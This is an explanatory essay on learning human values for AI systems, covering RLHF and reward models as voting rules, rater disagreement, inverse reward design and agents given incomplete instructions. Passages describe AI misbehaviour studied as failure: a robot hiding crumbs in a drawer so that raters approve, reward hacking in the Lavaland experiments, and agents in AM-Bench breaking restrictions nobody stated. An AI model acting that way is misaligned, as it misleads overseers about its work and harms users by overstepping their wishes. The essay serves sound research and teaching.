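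Even with a correct model of error, the method is not suited to vague standards. Suppose the owner wipes the counter 55% of the time when it has ten crumbs on it. Under noisy rationality with β = 1, this implies that wiping is worth ln(55/45) = 0.20 more to her than leaving the crumbs. The method gives this same precise number whether she slightly prefers wiping and sometimes makes a mistake, or ten crumbs is a borderline case for her.

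The robot can miss disagreement in a similar way. If the owner always puts the pans in the drawer and her partner always puts them on the hob, a log that doesn't record who moved them can show an even split. The gap is then zero, so the robot will conclude that the household doesn't mind where the pans go, even though both people mind a great deal. Recording who moved each pan would correct that mistake, but the robot would still have to decide where to put the pans.

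## Can it learn values from people's judgments of its answers?

A robot that only watches the household gets no feedback on its own work. To get some, it could tidy the same counter in two ways, photograph both results and ask people which photo they prefer. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a system on many judgments like this. Developers use it mainly for language models, the systems behind chatbots, where raters usually compare two answers to the same question.

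### From comparisons to a trained system

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Developers start with a model that can already write passable answers, give it a prompt, take two of its answers, and record which one a rater prefers.

They then fit a *reward model*, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score, r. The Bradley–Terry formula connects scores with choices:

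P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the noisy rationality formula with two options and β set to 1, so a lead of 1.10 again means a 75% chance. Each comparison in the data adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the rater's actual choice. The penalty is 0.29 if that probability was 75% and 1.39 if it was 25%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the total penalty. Since the reward model takes any text as input, it can also score answers that nobody has rated.

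In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the system to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. If this step worked perfectly, the result would be:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(k × score)

The number k sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. For the counter with ten crumbs, 55% in favour of wiping means a lead of 0.20. A robot that wiped such counters half the time before training will wipe 55% of them afterwards if k is 1 and 88% if k is 10. Halpern and colleagues warn that training can magnify small errors in the scores in this way. It can also make a robot do the same thing almost every time in a borderline case.

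### Shortcuts, AI judges and checklists

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the language model without a separate reward model. Rearranging the last equation gives the score of an answer as log(new probability ÷ old probability) ÷ k, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The constant cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from another, so developers can put the probabilities straight into the formula and train the language model on the comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that DPO has the same problem as RLHF when raters disagree, because it contains no theory of whose preferences count.

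By 2026, human comparisons were one of several training signals. For mathematics and coding, developers often automatically check whether the answer is correct. *RUBAS* (2026) describes checklists, or *rubrics*, as an alternative for tasks that need judging on several dimensions. Language models also increasingly replace people as judges, sometimes following written principles.

In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), for example, a language model scores a research report from 0 to 4 on each criterion, and the main part of the reward is a weighted average of these scores. A kitchen rubric might give "unfinished drinks left alone" a weight of 2 and "counter clear" a weight of 1. A robot that gets full marks on the first and half marks on the second earns (2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.83. In some methods, each prompt has its own criteria, and *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) describes a method of this kind that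 revises the criteria during training.

A rubric shows the reasons behind a score, but somebody still has to decide what goes on it. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small trial with 402 prompts and about seven expert-curated criteria for each. After training, 30 of 81 test answers met every criterion, up from 21. The judge was another language model, so its verdicts could be wrong even though they were easy to read.

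Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that human preferences remain central to safety training, personalization and evaluation. Even when a model judges the answers, people's opinions shape what counts as helpful or acceptable.

### What a comparison records

Judgments are useful because people recognize good behaviour more easily than they define it. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two chatbots. Most readers could pick a favourite, though few could write a formula for a good goldfish poem. Likewise, the owner can look at two photos and prefer the one with the dough still on the counter, even if she would never have thought to mention dough in an instruction. With enough examples, a reward model can learn a standard that nobody has put into words.

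*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that the comparison doesn't record why a rater preferred an answer, how strongly, or whether she was choosing for herself or for the public good. Suppose the owner prefers the photo without the spice jars. She might dislike the jars, or she might want room to roll out pastry. Her reason affects what the robot should do if it ever finds the jars on a shelf where nobody rolls pastry.

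*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) tested how well ten language models could predict which of two chatbot answers people had chosen. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none reached 0.74 from the text alone. Adding four measurements, such as answer length and whether the answer was a refusal, raised the best result to 0.84. Those measurements all come from the same text, so part of the original shortfall was due to the models rather than the people whose choices they were predicting.

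A single score also doesn't show whether raters disagree or find two answers about equally good, the same problem as with the household log and the pans. If 100 raters divide evenly between the photo of the drawer and the photo of the hob, the two photos get equal scores whether the raters have firm views or picked at random.

Asking the same people again would help distinguish indifference from disagreement. People who don't care will repeat their first choice only half the time, while people with firm views will stick to theirs. Halpern and colleagues describe a related mathematical result. With one comparison per rater, universal indifference looks the same as an even split between opposing views, but two per rater are enough to work out the mix of preferences if those preferences have a fairly simple structure.

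### Hidden context

Many of these gaps are examples of *hidden context*, which *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines as anything that affects a person's judgment but is missing from the reward model's input. The paper identifies several ways it arises.

A rater's judgment may depend on something the system doesn't know, such as that guests are coming tonight. Developers may also pool data from raters who followed different instructions. In one widely used dataset from the AI company Anthropic, some raters chose the more helpful answer and others chose the less harmful one, and the combined data may not show which instruction applied. Raters also differ from one another, and developers usually pool their choices anonymously. Even a single rater's mood or attention can vary from one comparison to the next.

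The robot should learn about the guests and ignore the bad mood, but a reward model that has no information about either has to combine all the judgments into one score for each option. Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out the rule it uses.

### Why preference learning works like an election

The rule is the *Borda count*, a voting method. Standard preference learning ranks options by their Borda count, which in this setting is an option's average chance of beating the alternatives.

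The proof is short if we assume unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each option any score. Each photo of the kitchen has an actual win rate, which is how often raters prefer it to the other photos on average, and a predicted win rate, which we calculate from the current scores with the Bradley–Terry formula. If a photo's predicted win rate is too low, raising its score reduces the total penalty, and if it is too high, lowering its score does. So when the penalty is as small as possible, the predicted and actual win rates must match for every photo.

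Every photo is compared with the same set of alternatives (counting a photo against itself as a tie), so of any two photos, the one with the higher score has the higher predicted win rate. Since predicted and actual win rates match, the photo that wins more often must also have the higher score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues construct an example that shows how odd the result can be. Its numbers can describe three ways to leave a kitchen:

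| Option | What it is worth to people | Average worth | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in cupboards | 10 to 60% of people, 0 to the rest | 6 | 60% |
| Neat piles on the counter | 3 to 90% of people, 1 to the rest | 2.8 | 65% |
| Left as it was | 2 to everyone | 2 | 25% |

The cupboards have the highest average worth, and 60% of people prefer them to each of the other options. But the neat piles get the highest score, because people prefer them to the untouched kitchen 90% of the time. If the developers had left out the untouched kitchen, the cupboards would have scored highest.

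*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) observes that RLHF therefore has the known weaknesses of Borda count, including that it can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head. Halpern and colleagues add that language models tend to produce many near-copies of the same answer, and the number of copies in the data can change the scores. They also say that Borda count is appealing because it favours options that most people find acceptable over divisive ones, though critics say this rewards blandness.

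Many developers clean their data by replacing the individual votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model, which can change the voting rule. The cupboards would then count as winning every comparison and would come first. Halpern and colleagues identify the resulting method as the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests an option wins.

Real reward models also have to score millions of possible answers with a limited number of parameters, so they follow these rules only approximately. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a simple kind of reward model can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the other.

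### The student-aid example

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm to people with the example of a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. Suppose 80% of the users come from high-income families. Say each of them loses 1 point in wasted time by reading about the grant, while each low-income student gains 10 points (the point values are invented).

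average benefit = 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2

Showing the information does more good than harm on average. But it wins only 20% of comparisons, so its score relative to leaving it out is ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, and the chatbot learns to leave it out. The votes and the score would be the same even if the grant were worth 1,000 points to each low-income student.

Recording the context would solve this particular problem. A chatbot that knew which students had low incomes could tell them about the grant and leave it out for everyone else. The students' judgments conflict only because the data combine two different situations.

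Preference learning doesn't always go wrong like this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks options by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. The grant example doesn't meet that condition because the grant matters far more to a few people than other content matters to anyone. They also warn that always catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

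A cleverer algorithm can't fix the problem using comparisons alone. To prove this, Siththaranjan and colleagues describe two populations choosing between option A, which is worth 0 to everybody, and option B:

- In the first population, B is worth +3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, so its average is +1.
- In the second, B is worth +1 to half the people and −3 to the other half, so its average is −1.

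B gets exactly 50% of the votes in both populations. Any algorithm that uses only the votes must therefore give the same answer for both, although B is better on average in the first and worse in the second.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures how much a method can lose in this way. *Distortion* is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the trained system delivers, so a distortion of 2 means that people get half of what they could have had. Halpern and colleagues report that, in the worst case, the distortion of standard reward learning grows at least in proportion to how reliably raters choose what they prefer. More reliable raters can make the result worse because inconsistency is a sign of weak preference. Someone who hardly cares will waver between two options, while someone who cares a great deal will keep choosing the same one. If everyone always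 picks their favourite, the votes no longer show who cares more.

### Why a rater might lie

Under Borda count, people can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences. Suppose five raters compare three places for the pans. Three rank them drawer, hob, oven, and the other two rank them hob, drawer, oven.

If everyone is honest, the drawer beats the hob 60% of the time and the oven every time, for an average of 80%. The hob averages 70%, so the drawer wins. But the two hob supporters can pretend to prefer keeping the pans in the oven to keeping them in the drawer. The drawer then beats the oven only 60% of the time, and its average falls to 60%. The hob's average is still 70%, so the hob wins, and the data now include a preference for the oven over the drawer that nobody has.

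*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a training method strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other raters do. It also defines a weaker version that allows a small gain. Paid raters who will never use the system have little reason to lie. The incentive to lie matters more when a product learns from its own users, especially if they are organized and care about the outcome.

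### Why raters disagree

People disagree about answers too often for developers to treat disagreement as a rare problem. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better, with at least one of them holding more than a slight preference, in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

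The team read samples of these pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A pair can have more than one cause, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The request was open to different readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
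| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to answer or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Which of two refusals was better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

These proportions are rough, because three members of the team agreed only moderately when they labelled the same examples. But style comes up much more often than factual errors, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than rating mistakes.

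Reward models don't register disagreement between raters well. One model predicted the 1-to-5 scores that HelpSteer2's raters gave. The average gap between its scores for two answers was 1.57 points when the raters agreed on a winner, 0.86 when most called the pair a tie, and 1.34 when they had strong preferences in opposite directions. The model therefore treated strong disagreement more like agreement than like a tie.

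*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found similar overconfidence in models that learned to classify social media posts from majority labels. The overconfidence appeared at the border between "hateful" and "merely offensive", where one would expect people to disagree because the distinction is vague. The evidence comes from one dataset with three raters per post, and a two-to-one vote might only mean that one person misread the post. The paper hypothesizes that the finding extends to RLHF.

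Ghafouri and colleagues question whether some of these judgments express preferences at all. They looked for people who had rated the same thing more than once. One rater saw the same exchange three times, in which a user says hello and the chatbot offers to help, and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another rated the harmfulness of two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which differed only in wording, at 100 and 0. Across three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

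The team distinguishes several explanations for unstable ratings. A rater may have no opinion about a greeting but give a number because the form requires one. Another may form an opinion on the spot from whatever seems important. One person rated a chatbot's neutral answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another. Neutrality can look balanced or evasive, and she may have noticed a different side of it each time. This is close to the inconsistency in the spice jar example, because both ratings may have been sincere.

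These findings limit what we can conclude from *Diverging Preferences*. Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes of disagreement from the answers, and someone who chose at random between a long answer and a short one could seem to prefer short ones. But Ghafouri and colleagues classified only 44 cases in detail and chose them because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so their examples don't show how common random answers are overall.

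Dropping the inconsistent raters is not safe either. When Ghafouri and colleagues did this, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so keeping only them makes the standard stricter. It is not yet clear whether this produces a better reward model. Dropping raters is also partly a decision about whose judgment should count, even if developers think of it as quality control.

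Consistency checks can also miss disagreements about what a word means. If developers ask raters to choose the more "helpful" answer, one may take this to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each can apply her own reading consistently. More data won't resolve this disagreement, but clearer instructions might.

### Judging what they can't see

A rater with firm, consistent values can still give misleading feedback if she doesn't know what the system did. Suppose the robot sweeps the crumbs into the cutlery drawer and shows her a photo of the clean counter, and she approves. If the reward model's input is the robot's full log, it learns to reward sweeping crumbs into the drawer. Training may then favour work that looks good to raters even when it is done badly.

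*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes modeling what the rater believes happened and learning her values from that. In the simplest case, where the rater sees less than the system does, the reward model should be trained only on what she saw. The robot's reward model would then link her approval to a clean counter and not to the crumbs in the drawer.

This could also help with events she can't see. If other photos show open drawers, and she always rejects the photos with dirty ones, the reward model can learn that she dislikes dirty drawers. Developers could then apply the model to the full log, where the hidden crumbs would lower the robot's score. But if she has never judged a dirty drawer, her feedback doesn't show how much she minds one.

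The proposal is mostly theoretical, and it needs an accurate account of what raters believe, which is another assumption that their choices can't fully confirm. If a rater approves of a photo with a suspiciously clean counter, she may not have thought about the drawer, or she may have guessed and not cared.

*RLHS* (2025) instead collects feedback after the rater has seen a simulation of what the answer led to. People are more certain about outcomes they have experienced than about predictions, so they are harder to sway. For example, the owner can judge the robot's work better once she has opened the drawer to get a fork.

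Sometimes raters see everything but lack the knowledge to judge it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fluent wrong answers and unnecessarily long ones among those that raters tend to prefer by mistake. It suggests fact-checking and expert raters for the first problem and evaluations that control for length for the second. These remedies are sensible when there is a fact to check, but they don't help a rater decide how much mess is acceptable on a weeknight.

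### What developers have to supply

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, pooling judgments works reasonably well when raters understand the question in the same way, they have stable views about it, and the rating task doesn't distort those views. Many comparisons between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one probably meet these conditions. In such cases, RLHF can resolve much of a system's uncertainty about what people want, even when nobody could have written the standard down.

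For context-dependent values, the data must again include the relevant circumstances, this time in the reward model's input. Developers often don't know in advance which circumstances matter, so it helps to collect raters' reasons as well as their choices. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) also urges developers to keep each rater's labels separate, because nobody can recover a split among raters or a genuine tie from a dataset that contains only the majority's choice. Developers can also use separate labels to train models that predict a spread of scores.

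When a standard is vague, a 55–45 vote on ten crumbs may describe the borderline quite well. A problem arises when training pushes the robot to give the majority's answer nearly every time.

When people keep disagreeing, developers also have to choose how to combine their preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) asks whether the goal should be an average, a separate standard for each group, a personal standard for each user, or something that works reasonably well for everyone. Developers who fit one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's votes are using an approximate Borda count, even if they didn't intend to.

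## Can a stated goal be read as evidence of what was meant?

The engineer's first rule gave the household robot one point per object put away, so the robot put the rising dough in the fridge. The rule was still evidence of what she wanted. Perhaps she had tried it in a trial kitchen that held only cups and plates, where it worked well. A robot that knew this could infer that she wanted cups and plates put away, and that the rule didn't show what she wanted done with dough.

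*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into an algorithm. It treats the proxy reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, not as the definition of it. The method resembles inverse reinforcement learning, except that the behaviour the robot learns from is the designer writing a reward function.

### From a written rule to a range of possible wishes

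The premise is that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. As a formula:

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[w\* · φ(ξ)])

- w̃ is the list of weights the engineer wrote, such as +1 for each object put away.
- w\* is the list of weights that would express what she wanted. The robot doesn't know it.
- M̃ is the trial kitchen, or whatever other situations she designed the reward for.
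- ξ is one run of a robot that pursues w̃ in the trial kitchen, and φ(ξ) counts the features of that run, such as objects put away and minutes taken.
- w\* · φ(ξ) multiplies each count by its true weight and adds up the results, which gives what the run was really worth to her. E averages this over the runs the robot might make.
- β is the reliability number from noisy rationality, and here it measures how good she is at designing rewards.

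Bayes' rule then reverses the formula, going from the weights she wrote to the weights she may have wanted.

In a simple example, a trial kitchen has one dirty plate, and the engineer can choose only between a rule that makes the robot put the plate away and a rule that makes it leave the plate. She writes the first rule. The robot initially assigns a probability of one third to each of three possible true weights for moving the plate, and β is 1.

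| True weight on moving the plate | Chance she would write this rule | Robot's new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | 99.3% | 66.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 33.3% |
| −5 | 0.7% | 0.4% |

The owner has left her medicine on the counter. The trial kitchen had no medicine on its counter, so both rules lead to the same result there, whatever the true weight on moving medicine is. The middle column is therefore 50% in every row, and the robot's estimate stays at a third each for −5, 0 and +5. Even if the engineer's file contains a 0 for medicine, the robot has no more reason to believe that the true weight is 0 than that it is −5.

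### Why the exact calculation is expensive

Each percentage in the middle column comes from dividing by a total over every rule the engineer might have written. For a true weight of +5, the chance is exp(5) ÷ (exp(5) + exp(0)). The total is easy to calculate with two rules, but a realistic reward function may have dozens of weights that can each take any value. A computer has to plan the robot's behaviour under each possible rule to find out what that rule would have been worth. The total also has to be recalculated for every candidate list of true weights.

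The robot needs the division. Without it, a weight of +5 would score exp(5), about 148, against 1 for a weight of 0, and the robot would be 99% sure of +5. A candidate that rated everything the robot could do highly would score even higher, even though it would have given the engineer no reason to prefer one rule to another.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two approximations. The first plans the robot's behaviour under a random sample of the rules the engineer could have written, and sums over only those. The second sums over everything the robot could have done in the trial kitchen instead of over rules, which turns the calculation into the maximum entropy method that Ziebart and colleagues used on taxi drivers. In effect, the robot works out how it would behave under the written rule in the trial kitchen, then learns from that behaviour as if somebody had demonstrated it β times.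 The better the robot assumes the engineer is at writing rewards, the larger β is.

### Acting on a range of answers

The average of −5, 0 and +5 is 0, so a planner that maximizes average reward is indifferent to moving the medicine. Any small incentive then determines what the robot does. If wiping up the crumbs under the packet earns 1 point, the robot moves the packet, which the owner may have left out so that she wouldn't miss a dose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that averaging discards the uncertainty that the inference identified.

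They use worst-case planning instead. The robot samples weights from its posterior and picks the plan whose lowest score under those weights is highest. Moving the medicine scores −5 + 1 = −4 at worst and leaving it scores 0, so the robot leaves it.

The system can look for the worst weights once for the whole run, or separately at every step. Searching at every step worked better in the team's preliminary tests, probably because the sample of weights is limited. With a search at every step, the system can protect both medicine and knives if one set of weights penalizes moving medicine and another penalizes moving knives. A search over the whole run needs a single set that penalizes both.

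Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, and the choice of reference point can reverse the robot's decision. If the engineer's software records "medicine left out" instead of "medicine moved", moving the packet scores 0 and leaving it scores +5, 0 or −5. The evidence is the same, and an averaging planner would behave as before. But leaving the medicine now has a worst case of −5, so the cautious robot puts it away.

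Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider three reference points for comparing a robot's plans. If the robot compares each plan with the situation it finds, it tends to stay put when unsure. If it compares each plan with typical results from training, it tries to reproduce those results. The third option is to compare each plan with the other plans available. Using the training results worked best in their tests, perhaps because the test maps were so similar to the training map, and the team expects the right choice to vary with the situation. Leaving things as they were found seems a sensible default for medicine, but not for a gas ring that somebody forgot to turn off.

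### Lavaland

The main experiment takes place in a simulated grid called *Lavaland*. An engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. She designs its reward on a training map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass, and she doesn't think of lava. The test maps are 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the share of runs in which the robot touched lava when it used their method and when it followed the written reward literally.

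In the side-effect version, the robot has an indicator for each type of terrain, including lava. The training map has no lava, so every lava weight produces the same behaviour on it. The literal robot may drive straight across lava, while the cautious one treats the lava weight as unknown and goes round.

In the reward-hacking version, the robot has two sensors that always agree during training, so a reward based on either works equally well. On the test maps, the first sensor registers lava as the target and the second registers it as grass. A robot that takes its reward literally may head for the lava if that reward relies on the first sensor. With inverse reward design, a reward based on the second sensor is considered just as likely, so the robot goes to the target that both sensors recognize.

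Both versions are unrealistic because real robots don't come with an indicator for every hazard the designer forgot. In a harder version, the robot gets only 50 numbers for each square, and these vary with the terrain. Alice's reward is +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. She either fits a formula that predicts these rewards directly from 1,000 examples of the three terrains, or first trains a classifier to name the terrain and then assigns a reward to each name.

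The cautious robot avoided lava reliably in the simple versions, and it did about as well in the harder one when Alice's formula used the raw numbers. The classifier made the task much harder for every method. It has only three labels, so it must assign one of them to lava, and there is a fair chance that it labels at least one lava square as the target. By the time the inference starts, most of the signs that the square was unfamiliar are gone.

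These results show that the inference can make a robot cautious in the right places, but the measure counts only one kind of failure, so a robot that never left its starting square would get a perfect score. Alice was also simulated, and the team left studies of human designers for later.

### What the caution costs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. A kitchen robot built this way would not use a new dishwasher if the trial kitchen didn't have one. The researchers suggest using the robot's uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

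They also assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can measure. A single weight on "knife left out" can't make a knife on the chopping board acceptable during cooking and unacceptable when a toddler visits. The engineer would have to think of that combination and add a feature for it. If no weighted sum comes close to what she wants, none of the rewards the method considers will be right.

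Finally, the formula treats the designer's errors as random. If the engineer always tests the robot with the radio on, she will underrate the robot's noise in every rule she writes, and the robot will wrongly infer that she minds noise less than she does, much as in the smoking example of Evans and colleagues. Inverse reward design therefore needs a normative assumption too, along with an accurate record of what the engineer had in mind when she wrote the rule.

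### Learning from second-best choices

A finished reward function shows which behaviour the designer liked best in training, but reveals little about how she would rank the rest. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that buys flights. Its designer, Alice, would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the program's reward until it picks the best flight in training, a $7 nonstop. Because the program never wrongly picks an overnight flight there, she doesn't notice that she forgot to penalize them, and it later buys one.

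Active inverse reward design asks her to choose between a few candidate reward functions, including ones that lead to poor flights. Suppose one candidate would pick a $6 overnight flight and another an $8 daytime flight. Layovers aside, the overnight flight costs her the equivalent of $9, so she chooses the candidate that picks the daytime flight, and the program learns that she minds flying overnight. If there are ten candidates, her favourite is one of ten possibilities, but comparing the candidates in pairs can eventually reveal her full ranking, which is one of more than 3.6 million.

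The algorithm picks questions whose answers it can't predict but which should be clear to Alice. In another format, she adjusts one or a few weights while the rest stay fixed, and could watch the behaviour change as she moves a slider. In tests on flight shopping and a small navigation task, as few as five answers to randomly chosen small questions led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design, and actively chosen questions improved it further.

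All the users were simulated, and they made errors in the way the algorithm assumed. In one test, the algorithm wrongly assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features, when it depended on combinations of them. The algorithm became confident but still performed badly in new environments. A narrow posterior may therefore mean only that the algorithm considered too few candidate rewards.

The questions also can't reveal the weight of something that is missing from the training environment, such as lava or the owner's medicine. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) has the robot keep asking questions as it meets new environments, which it collects into batches. Until the answers arrive, the robot plans cautiously, either for the worst case or by subtracting a penalty from the average reward. The penalty is the variance times a multiplier that somebody has to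 choose. For the medicine, the variance of −5, 0 and +5 is about 16.7. With a multiplier of 0.1, the penalty outweighs the 1 point for the crumbs, and the robot leaves the medicine where it is. With a multiplier of 0.05, the penalty is less than 1 point, and the robot moves the medicine.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) starts from a task described in ordinary language. It helps a non-expert break the task into basic objectives, find measurable outcomes for each and select a smaller set of outcomes to reward. Preference questions then narrow down the weights on those outcomes. The method keeps every set of weights that fits the answers, rather than assigning each a probability, and stops when the remaining region is small enough. It therefore preserves ambiguity that the answers don't resolve. However, if the owner's Monday and Wednesday remarks about the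 spice jars both counted as answers, no set of weights would fit both.

### Corrections, off switches and instructions

People also provide evidence of what they value when they aren't writing reward functions or answering questions. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) interprets many kinds of behaviour as a choice from a set of options. To interpret behaviour this way, a robot needs to know what else the person could have done and what each option would have led to. The noisy rationality formula then gives the probability of the person's choice under each possible reward function.

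Suppose the owner switches the robot off as it reaches for the dough, when she could have let it carry on. If β is 1, an owner for whom moving the dough is worth −5 would press the switch 99.3% of the time, and one for whom it is worth +5 would press it 0.7% of the time. These probabilities are the reverse of those in the table for the plate, so the probability the robot assigns to −5 rises to 66.2%. The robot has learned something about dough in general, as well as that it should stop today.

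Instructions work similarly. "Leave the dough alone" literally permits the robot to do nothing, but if she had wanted that, she could have said "stop". Suppose she wants the robot either to tidy around the bowl or to do nothing, and the plan she wants is worth 2 points and the other 0. Suppose also that a literal robot that hears "leave the dough alone" is equally likely to follow either plan, so the instruction is worth 1 point on average whichever she wants. "Stop" is worth 0 if she wants tidying and 2 if she doesn't. With β at 1, she would choose "leave the dough alone" 73% of the time if she wants the robot to tidy and 27% if she wants it to do nothing. After hearing that instruction, a robot that started at 50–50 is 73% sure that it should tidy around the bowl. Linguists call this *pragmatic* interpretation because it takes account of what the speaker chose not to say.

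Even the state of the room is evidence of what people want. Jeon and colleagues describe a robot that can cross a carpet or take a paved path. If the carpet is pristine, people have probably been avoiding it. In the kitchen, someone left a bowl of dough under a cloth deliberately and probably wants it there, whereas the crumbs are there by accident. To tell the difference, the robot needs some idea of how kitchens come to look the way they do.

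Using the same formula for all evidence lets the robot combine different kinds by multiplying the probabilities, provided that each piece is independent given the true reward. The robot can also work out which kind of evidence would be most useful next. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative at first, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning.

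The weak point is that the robot usually has to guess which options the person had. An owner who can't reach the top shelf never puts anything there, and a robot that assumes she could have will conclude that she dislikes the shelf. The online essay *introduction to choice set misspecification in reward* describes a way to simulate this mistake: a person can't move diagonally across a grid, but the robot learning from her paths assumes that she can. A robot can misread the off switch in the same way, because she may have pressed it to take a phone call in peace. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

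### Language models and incomplete instructions

Today's language models can respond to "leave the dough alone" without a list of alternative sentences, because they have learned from large amounts of text what people usually mean. But a request can still differ from what the user wants. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a user's prompt as the proxy reward and the user's intent as the true reward. The intent includes requirements the user took for granted and alternatives the user rejected without writing them down.

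*Implicit Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to turn on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment. Silencing every call follows the instruction, but the user may expect an exception for emergency contacts.

Inferring unstated needs seems to help in simple cases. *AURA* (2026) tested an assistant on 100 questions that hid what the user wanted to know. For instance, someone who asks where a colleague is may want to know whether she is free. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well the answers covered the hidden need, literal answers scored 0.22, an ordinary assistant that could look things up scored 0.73, and one with an explicit step for inferring intent scored 0.80. Most of the improvement over literal answers therefore came without the explicit step, which helped most when the wording gave no hint of the need. Another language model did the scoring, so the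 result partly depends on how that model interprets what people mean.

AI agents do much worse when the missing information is a restriction. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks with complete instructions and removed parts of the instructions or made them ambiguous. They ran five recent models in four software frameworks, for 20,160 runs in total. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the original task and respected all its original restrictions.

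| Instructions | Finished the task | Respected restrictions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Restrictions ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Restrictions missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When nobody mentioned the restrictions, the agents finished as many tasks as before and broke the restrictions almost every time. They acted as if unmentioned restrictions did not exist, like the literal robot with lava. The comparison is a little unfair, since a careful person might guess that a file of passwords is off limits but could hardly guess every rule in someone else's office. The low scores for missing goals also include cases where agents sensibly stopped to ask for information and got no reply.

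It also matters which part of a goal is unclear. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that agents managing software systems usually coped with a loosely worded request if it could refer to only one thing. Most errors came from uncertainty about which system the request referred to. "Do something about the pan" is clear enough in a kitchen with one pan, but even "put the pan away" is unclear in a kitchen with six.

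### When there was no exact intention

All this work on rewards assumes that an exact intention exists. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try to recover the true reward function, and Mindermann and colleagues assume that the designer knows it implicitly. In the theoretical paper *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the designer still assigns an exact number to every outcome, but uses a proxy because the true function is too complex to write down.

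This assumption does little harm in the lava and medicine cases. Alice never thought about lava, but she would have rejected it at once if somebody had mentioned it. The owner who said "tidy" would have had a firm view about her medicine, but she may have no view about ten crumbs.

Inverse reward design can't distinguish these cases. Suppose the trial kitchen had only two counters, one bare and one with thirty crumbs, and the engineer's rule made the robot wipe only the second. Any cutoff from one crumb to thirty fits equally well. If the robot starts with equal probabilities for all of them, it assigns a one-in-three chance that ten crumbs are untidy. That figure comes entirely from the two counters the engineer tried and the robot's starting assumption, so it doesn't show whether the owner has an opinion about ten crumbs.

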